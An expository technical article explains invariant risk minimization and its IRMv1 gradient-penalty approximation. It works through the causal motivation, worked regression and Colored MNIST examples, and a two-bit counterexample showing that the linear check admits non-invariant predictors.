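# Does Invariant Risk Minimization Recover Invariant Predictors? The Gap Between IRMv1 and the Full Formulation

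## Learning from several environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a prediction model on data from several sources to rely only on relationships that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because machine learning models often do well on data that resemble their training set but badly when conditions change. The idea comes from causal inference, where a relationship that holds when conditions change counts as evidence of causation.

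### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

The usual example is a model that distinguishes cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a neural network can get most pictures right by labelling green ones "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow on a beach. Real systems make similar mistakes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service, which labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence but did not detect a cow on a beach. They also trained a classifier on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Its error was 19% on new pictures from the training locations and 41% on pictures from other locations.

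A rise in error like this does not prove that the background is the cause. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, error fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so a new location still more than doubled the error with most of the background gone. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, includes a correct "water ouzel" prediction that relied on the surrounding water, and a jaguar mistaken for a cheetah although the model had focused on the animal. The background shortcut has nevertheless persisted since 2018, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes current models that infer objects from the scenes in which they usually appear.

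A model may use the grass even when the animal is in the picture, partly for a statistical reason. Unless the animal's shape determines the label in every picture, the background carries extra information about the label, and using it lowers the training error. The way networks learn also contributes. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, describes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) networks that learn a simple rule covering most of the training pictures and memorise the exceptions. Such a network reaches zero training error without learning what a cow looks like. The theory of IRM mostly concerns the statistical reason, which would remain even with unlimited data.

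Data often contain evidence about which correlations are stable, but ordinary training discards it. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% of those from the other. Pooling equal numbers from each and shuffling them gives a single set in which the figure is 85%, with no sign that it differed between countries. Keeping the countries separate shows that the link between grass and cows varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" stays the same.

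### Environments and risk

An environment is a setting that data comes from, such as a country, a hospital or a camera location. In the theory, each environment e is a probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. A predictor f turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function scores the prediction against the label. This section uses the squared loss, ½(f(X) − Y)², and, for labels that are either −1 or 1, the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−Y·f(X))). The risk R^e(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e.

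Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the predictor with the smallest total risk over the training environments, which amounts to pooling them. What one would like to minimise instead is the out-of-distribution risk,

R^OOD(f) = the maximum of R^e(f) over all environments e that could occur,

including those that nobody has sampled. Since the unseen environments are missing from the data, nobody can minimise this quantity directly, and a method has to use the differences between the training environments as a hint about the rest.

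Grass in the cow pictures is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label changes between environments. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the set of environments considered, and within a single country grass is a good predictor of the label.

### A worked example

In Example 1, Arjovsky and colleagues state the problem precisely using three numerical variables. Each arrow below means that the variable on its left gets its value from the expression on its right.

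- X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The full set of possible environments allows any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂, and any noise variance for Y up to some finite maximum.

A least-squares regression can use X₁, X₂ or both.

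| Inputs used | Coefficient on X₁ | Coefficient on X₂ | Both coefficients at σ² = 10 | Both coefficients at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| X₂ only | 0 | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0 and 0.952 | 0 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/(σ² + 1) | σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficients in every environment. The others vary because X₂ is Y plus noise of fixed variance, and the weight a regression gives X₂ depends on how uncertain Y is without it.

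ERM nevertheless relies almost wholly on X₂. All the variances and covariances in the example are linear in σ², so pooling the two environments in equal parts has the same effect as training in one environment with σ² = 15. The resulting predictor is 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂. Its risks in the training environments are about 0.46 and 0.48, far below the risks of 5 and 10 for the causal rule, "predict X₁".

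The ranking can reverse in new environments. At σ² = 0.1, the causal rule has risk 0.05 and the ERM predictor has risk 0.44. If an intervention fixes X₂ at one million, the ERM predictor is off by more than 900,000, while the causal rule's risk is unchanged. Because X₂ can be set arbitrarily high, the ERM predictor's out-of-distribution risk is infinite. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this risk is finite only for the causal rule.

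Giving the environments different weights does not help, because any weighting acts like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, which keeps the coefficient on X₂ between 0.91 and 0.95. Minimising the worst training risk fails for the same reason, since Arjovsky and colleagues show that it amounts to reweighting the training environments. Some methods for adapting models to new data require features whose distribution is the same in every environment. That requirement fails here too, because it would exclude X₁, the only feature worth keeping, whose variance changes with the environment.

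The case for preferring the causal rule depends on judging predictors by their worst case. At σ² = 15, or in any similar environment where X₂ remains a good copy of Y, ERM predicts much better. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about cows and camels in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures in one environment and 70% in another. A model that ignores the background is the safe choice if the match rate could drop to zero, but it can be less accurate than a model that uses the background in every new environment where the rate stays above 50%.

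### What makes a predictor invariant

Regression coefficients are of little use for photographs, so invariance needs a more general definition, which splits the predictor into two steps. A representation φ maps the input to features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction, so f(x) = w(φ(x)). ("Classifier" here includes regression models.) For the cow pictures, φ might remove the background and w might classify what is left.

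A predictor w∘φ is invariant over a set of environments if the same w is optimal on top of φ in all of them. Here, w is optimal in an environment if no other function of φ(X), linear or nonlinear, has lower risk there.

For the squared and logistic losses, this is equivalent to requiring that the conditional expectation E[Y | φ(X) = z] be the same in any two environments where the value z can occur. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) give a short proof in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* Since w can be any function, one can choose its value c = w(z) separately for each z. Under squared loss, the best c is m = E[Y | φ(X) = z]. Under logistic loss, it is log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), which is different for each m. So a single w can be optimal in every environment only if, for each z, m is the same in all environments where z can occur. Conversely, if this holds, the shared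 values of m determine such a w.

The proof has two qualifications. If φ(X) determines the label completely, m is 1 or −1 and the logistic loss has no finite minimiser, so Kamath and colleagues then require only a w that comes arbitrarily close to optimal. The condition also places no constraint on any z that occurs in just one environment, so a representation whose values never overlap between environments satisfies it automatically, even if its features are spurious.

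In Example 1, φ(X) = X₁ satisfies the definition because the expectation of Y given X₁ = z is z in every environment. With X₂ alone or with both variables, the conditional expectation changes with σ². Comparing coefficients was enough to show this because the variables are Gaussian, which makes the conditional expectations linear. More generally, *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) states that IRM's condition reduces to equal least-squares coefficients when φ selects a subset of the variables and the loss is squared error. This holds for linear prediction rules. If the true relationship is curved, equal coefficients do not guarantee equal conditional expectations.

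An invariant predictor is not necessarily useful. A constant φ discards the whole input, so the best prediction is the average label, and the resulting predictor is invariant whenever that average is the same in every environment. In both training environments of Example 1 the average of Y is 0, so always predicting 0 is invariant over them, but its risks are 10 and 20, twice those of the causal rule. (It would no longer be invariant if an environment fixed X₁ at 1,000, because the average of Y there would also be 1,000.) Because invariant predictors can have high risk, IRM minimises total training risk among them.

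Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that IRM's condition, which requires only equal averages, is strictly weaker than requiring the whole distribution of Y given the features to match across environments. The stronger requirement would exclude the constant predictor in Example 1, because the variance of Y differs between the environments. But it would also exclude X₁, because the noise around X₁ differs too. Even where the stronger requirement is appropriate, it does not single out one set of variables. Patel proves that, if the environments vary enough, the sets that meet it are exactly those containing every direct cause of Y and none of its effects, direct or indirect. These sets can also include any number of irrelevant variables.

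### From selecting variables to learning features

Statisticians compared environments to find causes before anyone did so to train neural networks. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) assume that Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, with the same noise distribution. This holds as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the input variables to see whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. It reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass.

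The guarantee has a short proof. If each test wrongly rejects with probability at most α, the set of true causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that set passes, it contains every variable the method reports, so the method names a false cause with probability at most α. The method may also name no cause at all, and data from a single environment provide no basis for naming one.

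This approach does not work well on photographs. It assumes that the inputs are themselves causes and effects, but Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation runs between the real-world things in front of the camera, not between pixels. No fixed subset of pixels represents the shape of a cow, because the cow appears in a different place in each picture. Searching through every subset is also infeasible, since even an image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 of them. A cleverer search is unlikely to solve this problem in general. Gu and colleagues proved that just deciding whether a non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for two environments and linear relationships, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP.

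The method can fail on Example 1, even with only two inputs, because the noise breaks the assumption behind its guarantee. Given X₁, the variance of Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects X₁, the true cause. Peters and colleagues also offer a faster test, which fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of the errors across environments. The error variances are 0.92 and 0.96 for the regression on both variables, and closer still for the regression on X₂ alone. With a thousand samples per environment, the test would usually not detect either difference. The method would then report X₂, an effect of Y, as its cause.

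IRM compares only conditional expectations, so it tolerates changes in the noise, and it learns a representation instead of choosing among given variables. The exact problem is very hard to optimise, so in practice people use IRMv1, a simplified algorithm that checks only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether non-invariant predictors could pass this check. Seven years later, Lopez-Paz wrote that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited". Whether IRMv1 finds invariant predictors is a separate question from whether those predictors, when found, have lower risk than ERM's in environments not used for training.

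## From the IRM problem to the IRMv1 penalty

IRM's search for the invariant predictor with the lowest total training risk can be written as an optimisation problem over representations φ and classifiers w:

minimise Σₑ R^e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, w has the lowest risk R^e(w̄∘φ) of all functions w̄.

This version, which places no restriction on w, is exact IRM. It is hard to solve because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own. Checking whether a given φ is allowed requires finding the best classifiers on top of it in every environment and seeing whether the environments share one. The answer can change whenever φ changes, and a yes or no gives gradient descent no direction. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, add that two-level problems become much harder when the inner minimisation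 has more than one solution. That happens here whenever some feature value never occurs in one of the environments, because the classifier's output at that value doesn't affect the loss in that environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues reached IRMv1 by simplifying this problem one step at a time. Most of the steps cost something.

### From a constraint to a penalty

They first replaced the constraint with a penalty D(w, φ, e), which measures how far w is from optimal in environment e:

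Σₑ [R^e(w∘φ) + λ·D(w, φ, e)].

The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes violations of invariance, and λ = 0 gives ERM. Because the penalty replaces a hard constraint, a predictor can still rely partly on a spurious feature at any finite λ if doing so lowers the risk enough.

To get a penalty they could compute, they restricted w to linear functions of the features and took the squared loss. Ordinary least squares then gives the best classifier in each environment:

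w_e = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φY],

where φ stands for the column of features φ(X), and the expectations are taken in environment e. This restriction gives up far more than the first step did, because w now has to beat only the other linear functions of the features.

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and w_e, behaves badly in Example 1, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Suppose the representation passes on X₁ and c·X₂, and the classifier is w = (1, 0), which always predicts X₁. The representation is invariant only at c = 0. For any other c, the best classifier w_e undoes the scaling of X₂, so its weights are 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/((σ² + 1)c). Its squared distance from (1, 0) is (σ²/(σ² + 1))²·(1 + 1/c²), which grows without limit as c approaches zero. At c = 0 the distance drops to zero, because the second feature has vanished and its weight no longer matters.

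The table gives this distance for σ² = 10, together with two other measures of how far (1, 0) is from optimal.

| c | Squared distance from w to w_e | Violation of the normal equations | Risk that a better linear classifier would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 | 4.55 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 | 4.55 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 | 4.55 |

Gradient descent on the distance would push c away from zero, the only correct value. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance also approaches zero as c grows. With these numbers it levels off at 0.83 instead, but their objection is still valid because the penalty is smallest where the representation gives X₂ the most weight. Adding strong regularisation to the regression did not fix this.

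Their remedy was to remove the matrix inverse. The best linear classifier satisfies the normal equations, E[φφᵀ]w = E[φY], so one can penalise the amount by which w violates them:

D_lin = ‖E[φφᵀ]w − E[φY]‖².

In the example this equals σ⁴c², which is smooth in c and has its minimum at c = 0. D_lin is also zero exactly when w is optimal among linear classifiers, so it has the same zeros as the distance.

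When D_lin is not zero, its size depends on the scale of the features. *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues) compares it with the excess risk, which is the amount by which the best linear classifier on the same features would reduce the risk. With the factor ½ in the squared loss, D_lin is at least twice the excess risk times the smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ], and at most twice the excess risk times the largest. If the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the penalty can be tiny even when the excess risk is large. At c = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01, but a better classifier would reduce the risk, which is 5, by 4.55.

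The excess risk would be a more faithful penalty, but in this example it also has a jump. A classifier can recover X₂ from any nonzero multiple of it, so the excess risk stays the same as c shrinks and changes only when c reaches zero. D_lin is smooth here only because it assigns almost no penalty to a spurious feature scaled by a small c.

### Fixing the classifier at 1

Multiplying the features by a small number γ and dividing the classifier by γ leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged but multiplies D_lin by γ². Training could therefore drive the penalty towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant.

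Arjovsky and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing w in advance and training only φ. This works because the split between φ and w is arbitrary. The classifier can undo any invertible change to the features, so one can replace a nonzero linear w with any other nonzero vector and adjust φ so that the predictions stay the same.

It follows that w = (1, 0, …, 0) would do, in which case every feature but the first is irrelevant. The paper itself calls this an apparent paradox, and resolves it with a theorem (its Theorem 4) about linear predictors. Let the representation be a matrix Φ and the predictor a vector v = Φᵀw, and let each risk R^e be convex and differentiable. Then v comes from some Φ and some w that is optimal in every environment if and only if

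v·∇R^e(v) = 0 for every e.

To prove one direction, let v = Φᵀw and suppose that w is optimal on top of Φ in environment e. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is then zero, so Φ∇R^e(v) = 0, and multiplying by wᵀ gives v·∇R^e(v) = 0. For the other direction, suppose that v is orthogonal to the gradient in every environment. Then some Φ maps all those gradients to zero and has v in its row space, so v = Φᵀw for some w. The derivative of the risk with respect to this w is zero in every environment, and because the risk is convex, w is optimal in each one.

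v·∇R^e(v) is the rate at which the risk changes when all the predictions are multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. So the theorem reduces the search for a shared linear classifier to checking, in each environment, whether scaling the predictions up or down would lower the risk. One output and a classifier fixed at w = 1 are enough for this check.

Kamath and colleagues proved the corresponding result for representations of any form. Suppose w is optimal among linear classifiers on several features. Rescaling the predictor w∘φ gives another linear classifier on the same features, so it cannot lower the risk. The same predictors therefore pass the scalar check and the check against all linear classifiers, and they include every invariant predictor. The constraint becomes weaker only when arbitrary classifiers are restricted to linear ones, and the further restriction to scalars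 doesn't change it. Linear IRM minimises total training risk subject to this weaker constraint.

On Example 1, linear IRM works perfectly among linear predictors. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂, the condition is

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

If this holds at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the bracket and b² must both be zero, so two environments are enough to remove X₂. That leaves a² = a, whose only solutions are the zero predictor and the causal rule, "predict X₁". The causal rule has half the risk of the zero predictor.

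### The IRMv1 objective

For the squared loss with its factor of ½, the violation of the normal equations is exactly the gradient of the risk with respect to w. This suggested a penalty for other losses too, and it gives the final objective:

minimise over φ: Σₑ [R^e(φ) + λ·(∂R^e(w·φ)/∂w at w = 1)²].

Here φ is the whole predictor, usually a neural network, and w is a dummy that stays fixed during training. If the network has several outputs, w multiplies all of them. The derivative is E[(φ(X) − Y)·φ(X)] for the squared loss and −E[Y·φ(X)/(1 + exp(Y·φ(X)))] for the logistic loss.

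As *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) explains, the risk is convex in w with the squared or cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss is the two-class case of cross-entropy). A zero derivative at w = 1 therefore means that no other multiple of the predictions has lower risk. Without convexity, a zero derivative could instead mark a maximum or a flat stretch.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) notes that many papers use "IRMv1" whether they impose the scalar condition exactly or through a penalty. Here, "linear IRM" refers to the exact form and "IRMv1" to the penalized form, which becomes ERM at λ = 0 and approaches linear IRM as λ goes to infinity. IRMv1 is still the usual practical form of IRM, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, describes the same penalty with the dummy classifier fixed at 1.

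The difference between a large λ and an infinite one matters in Example 1. The ERM predictor from the first section has derivatives of +0.29 and −0.29 in the two environments, so its total penalty is only 0.17. Its total risk is 0.94, against 15 for the causal rule, so λ has to exceed about 82 before the causal rule has the lower objective. Even then, the causal rule does not minimize the objective at any finite λ. The squared penalty has zero slope where it reaches zero, while the risk still falls as X₂ gains weight, so giving X₂ a small weight lowers the objective. At λ = 1,000,000, the best predictor still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.03. That predictor is nearly causal in ordinary environments, but its out-of-distribution risk is still infinite, like ERM's.

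In outline, one version of the training loop looks like this:

```
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two independent minibatches A and B from e
        risk = average loss of φ on A and B together
        gA = derivative of the average loss of w·φ on A, at w = 1
        gB = derivative of the average loss of w·φ on B, at w = 1
        total = total + risk + λ · gA · gB
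    adjust the weights of φ to reduce total
```

The loop uses two minibatches (small random samples of the data) because squaring a single noisy estimate of the derivative gives too large a value on average. If a minibatch gives the derivative g plus random error, the average of its square is g² plus the variance of the error. When A and B are independent, their errors cancel on average and the expected product is g², though individual products can be negative. The PyTorch example in the 2019 paper does the same by splitting each environment's shuffled examples into two halves. It weights the risk by 0.00001 relative to the penalty, which amounts to λ = 100,000.

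This precaution can change which predictor has the lower estimated penalty. In Example 1, a single example's contribution to the causal rule's derivative has variance 100 in one environment and 400 in the other. Squaring the average over a minibatch of 100 examples would give the causal rule an expected penalty of 1 + 4 = 5, although its true penalty is zero. The ERM predictor's expected penalty would be about 0.7.

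### Why the problem stays non-convex

Convexity in w makes the check valid but does not make φ easy to find. Even for linear predictors with squared-error loss, the condition v·∇R^e(v) = 0 is a quadratic equation whose solutions form an ellipsoid through the origin. With several environments, the allowed predictors are the points where the ellipsoids meet. Arjovsky and colleagues note that these points can form separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor.

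Example 1 shows the consequence. For predictors of the form aX₁ with λ = 100, the objective is 30 at a = 0 and 15 at a = 1, but about 3,144 at a = 0.5. Training can avoid this peak by temporarily giving X₂ some weight. But the zero predictor and the causal rule are isolated solutions, so every path between them incurs some penalty, and a large enough λ can trap gradient descent near the zero predictor.

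*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) finds the same shape in a model with a single coefficient β. In each environment the penalty is the square of −cβ + qβ², where c and q depend on the environment, so it is zero at β = 0 whatever the data. If β is the product of two weights, as in a very small two-layer network, the penalty's lowest-order term is fourth order in those weights, so the penalty has little influence while the weights are small, unless λ is large. In a larger network, φ is a non-convex function of its weights, which would make even ERM non-convex.

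### The authors' own caveat

Arjovsky and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the concern that the linear check might be too weak. A flexible enough φ can absorb any classifier, so every invariant predictor can be written as 1·φ. But the check may also give non-invariant predictors a penalty of zero. In their example, φ outputs 0 for every input. Every linear classifier then predicts 0, so all are equally good and the penalty is zero. If the average label is not zero, however, a classifier that adds a constant would do better, so the predictor is not invariant.

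*Invariant Risk Minimization* relies on the risk term to remove such cases. The zero predictor has high risk, and the paper argues that, more generally, minimising the risk would push φ until the fixed classifier was optimal among all functions, not just linear ones.

With one environment this argument works. If some function h of the predictions has lower risk, the network can learn h∘φ in place of φ, and the best such h also passes the scaling check. With several environments, an h that lowers the total risk may leave predictions too large in one environment and too small in another, in which case the penalty blocks the improvement. The argument therefore does not rule out a non-invariant predictor that passes the check with low risk.

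The authors did not claim that it did. They left three questions for future work:

- Are there non-invariant predictors that neither the risk term nor the penalty would discard?
- What would one gain by checking against nonlinear classifiers?
- How could one build a penalty that does this?

Kamath and colleagues later answered the first with a counterexample that has only two binary inputs.

Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), repeats the questions and explains why the last one is hard. Arjovsky calls a penalty W-invariant if a value of zero guarantees that the classifier w is optimal within a chosen family W. IRMv1's penalty meets this condition for linear classifiers because the risk is convex in the classifier. For nonlinear classifiers, such as small neural networks, the risk is generally not convex, so the gradient may be zero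 at a saddle point rather than an optimum. Arjovsky describes finding algorithms for such families as "a completely open research problem".

Elsewhere the paper describes the gradient penalty as "likely very suboptimal". It also proves that two environments suffice for a family of problems that includes its main experiment, but the proof assumes equal conditional expectations. That is the constraint of exact IRM, which the algorithm does not enforce.

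### Colored MNIST and early confidence

The caveat at first attracted less attention than the experiments. One set of experiments extended Example 1 to 20 input variables, in some cases adding hidden common causes or mixing the inputs so that no single input was a cause. With three environments of 1,000 samples each, IRMv1 recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in every setting, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude below ERM's. The paper also proved a generalisation theorem for linear problems with enough environments that differ sufficiently from one another.

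The best-known experiment is Colored MNIST, which uses MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues built it as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), then swap it with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

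The digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. Because the labels are noisy, colour carries information about the label that shape does not, as the background can in the cow pictures.

The authors trained small fully connected networks on this task and averaged the results over ten runs.

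| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM did much worse than guessing in the test environment because it relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy was above the 85% that colour allows on average, so it must also have memorised some of the noisy labels. IRMv1's test accuracy was almost 50 points higher than ERM's, even though it was given no indication that colour was the problem. It came within about six points of the greyscale network, which is an oracle because its designers removed the colour by hand.

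This result was a good reason for optimism in 2019. The inputs were images and the model was a nonlinear network, so the method seemed to work outside the linear setting of the theorem. But it was one artificial task, and IRMv1's settings had been chosen with the help of test accuracy. The learned predictor was also not fully invariant. Its accuracy fell by about four points between training and test, compared with half a point for the greyscale network. When the frequency of label 1 was plotted against the network's output, the curves for the different environments were closer together than ERM's but separated at the extremes, which "Invariant Risk Minimization" attributes to small samples there. Some of the curves also had shapes that no linear classifier could reproduce, and the paper suggests that nonlinear checks might help.

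Later work on the same task showed that the result depends on the training procedure. According to *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the code, the original program starts with a penalty weight of zero, so training begins as ERM, and then raises the weight abruptly to a high value. The original experiments also computed each gradient on the full training set. When Zhang and colleagues switched to small batches, IRMv1's accuracy, averaged over several test environments, rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. They think the noise in small batches helps training escape poor local minima.

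The starting point makes a larger difference. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), two of whom had co-written the original paper, found in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* that IRMv1 reached 54.0% from random initial weights and 68.9% after ERM training. Too much ERM training could reduce performance, by more than 20 points for some of the nine methods they tested. They then started IRMv1 and five other methods from a network that already used only the digit. Even with the largest penalty weight they had considered, training moved the networks back towards using colour.

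They suggest that the penalty may be too weak to hold the solution in place, or that spurious predictors may also satisfy the constraint. The first problem occurs in Example 1 at every finite λ. The second should not arise on the original Colored MNIST, the task that made IRMv1 well known, if data are unlimited and training finds the true minimum. Kamath and colleagues calculated that, for the squared loss, linear IRM then selects the same predictor as exact IRM.

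## Why the linear check admits non-invariant predictors

Every invariant predictor passes the linear check, but so do some predictors that rely on spurious features. Kamath and colleagues found examples with only two binary inputs where linear IRM returns a non-invariant predictor even with unlimited data and any number of similar training environments. In their main example, linear IRM also does worse than ERM in a new environment.

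### Which predictors pass

A predictor passes the scalar check if, in every training environment, no multiple of it has lower risk. Kamath and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 that every invariant predictor passes, and that using a linear classifier on d features instead of a scalar does not make the check stricter.

To prove this, choose a vector v of length 1 and use the d features f(x)v. The linear classifier v maps these features back to f(x). Any other linear classifier u gives (u·v)f(x), which is a multiple of f and so has no lower risk than f.

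The proof works because IRM only requires that some representation exist on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. The d features in the proof are copies of a single number, so a linear classifier on them can only rescale f.

Exact IRM allows the same choice of representation. It is stricter because an arbitrary classifier on top of f can change each predicted value separately, while a linear one can only multiply them all by the same factor.

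### Calibration in every environment

For squared loss, one can write down exactly what the linear check leaves out. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* does this by perturbing the predictor's output. Suppose one adds a small amount of some function g(f) to the prediction f. In environment e, the risk then changes at the rate

E[(f − Y)·g(f)].

If f is invariant, this rate is zero in every environment for every function g. The converse also holds: the squared loss is convex, so if the rate is zero for every g, no function of f has a lower loss than f.

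Let g equal 1 when the prediction is t and 0 otherwise. The condition becomes E[Y | f = t] = t, so the average label among inputs with prediction t is t. A predictor with this property for every t is calibrated. For squared loss, then, the invariant predictors are exactly those calibrated in every environment.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, illustrate the idea with a classifier that predicts illness. Among patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.9, the true rate of illness is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. This difference suggests that the classifier relies on something whose relationship to illness varies between hospitals.

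Calibration requires slightly more than stability. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) describes a model whose predicted probabilities are off by 0.1 in the same direction in every environment. A given output corresponds to the same true probability in every environment, so the output is an invariant representation, but the predictor is invariant in IRM's sense only after a classifier corrects the error. Wald and colleagues prove that such a correction always exists for binary labels and that it does not raise the mean squared error in any training environment.

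The linear check uses only one function, g(f) = f. If the predictor takes finitely many values t, the check requires that

Σₜ P(f = t) · t · (t − E[Y | f = t]) = 0

in each environment. The last factor is the calibration error at t. Calibration requires every one of these errors to be zero, but the linear check requires only that their weighted sum be zero. A predictor can therefore be too confident on some inputs and not confident enough on others, and still pass. Errors at t = 0 have no weight at all, which is why a predictor that always outputs 0 passes even when the average label is not 0.

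### The two-bit environments

To see whether such cancellation happens in practice, Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to three binary variables with values 1 and −1:

- The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The feature x₁ equals Y, except that its sign flips with probability α.
- The feature x₂ equals Y, except that its sign flips with probability β, which depends on the environment.

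The two flips are independent. The feature x₁ stands for the digit and x₂ for the colour. In the main example α = 0.1, and the two training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The digit matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second. Unlike in the original Colored MNIST, the stable feature is also the more reliable one.

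Only two predictors are invariant here. There are four possible inputs, and a representation amounts to a way of grouping them. Kamath and colleagues calculated the average label in each of the 15 possible groups and found that only five of these averages do not depend on β. Those five groups allow three representations:

- **All inputs together.** The average label is 0, which gives the zero predictor.
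- **Inputs grouped by whether the digit and colour agree.** The average label is 0 in both groups, which gives the zero predictor again, even though this representation uses the colour.
- **Inputs grouped by digit.** The average label is 1 − 2α or −(1 − 2α), which gives the predictor (1 − 2α)·x₁.

With α = 0.1, exact IRM chooses 0.8x₁, since its risk is lower than the zero predictor's.

### Solving for the predictors that pass

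Changing the signs of the label and both features together leaves the probabilities the same, so it is natural to look first at odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both features do. On two bits, these are exactly the linear predictors w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Kamath and colleagues found the odd solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou, a co-author of the IRM paper, then derived them by hand.

Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. These are the correlations of the digit and the colour with the label, so E[x₁Y] = a, E[x₂Y] = b and E[x₁x₂] = ab. A predictor passes the linear check if E[f²] = E[fY], which here means

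w₁² + w₂² + 2abw₁w₂ = aw₁ + bw₂.

Moving everything to the left and collecting the terms that contain b gives

(w₁² + w₂² − aw₁) + b·w₂(2aw₁ − 1) = 0.

This has to hold for two different values of b, so both w₁² + w₂² − aw₁ and w₂(2aw₁ − 1) must be zero. If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is 0 or a. Otherwise w₁ = 1/(2a), and w₂² = ½ − 1/(4a²). The four solutions are

- f₀ = 0,
- a·x₁, the predictor that exact IRM chooses,
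- f₁ = x₁/(2a) + x₂·√(½ − 1/(4a²)),
- f₂ = x₁/(2a) − x₂·√(½ − 1/(4a²)).

The square root is real and nonzero only if a² > ½, so f₁ and f₂ exist only when α is below about 0.1464 or above about 0.8536. When a² = ½, both equal a·x₁.

With α = 0.1, f₁ is about 0.625x₁ + 0.331x₂. Its output has the same sign as the digit, with magnitude 0.9557 when the digit and colour agree and 0.2943 when they differ.

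Raising the colour's reliability b by one unit raises E[fY] by w₂, because the colour then carries more information about the label. It also raises E[f²] by 2aw₁w₂, because the colour agrees with the digit more often and the two features add up to larger predictions. These increases are equal when w₁ = 1/(2a), so the linear check gives the same result for every b. For f₁, both E[fY] and E[f²] equal ½ + w₂b.

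Example 1 has no such solution, because its equations force the weight on X₂ to be zero. Arjovsky and colleagues' general theorem for linear problems assumes that the label is a linear function of the stable features plus independent noise. As Kamath and colleagues point out, flipping the sign of a bit is not that kind of noise, so the theorem does not apply here.

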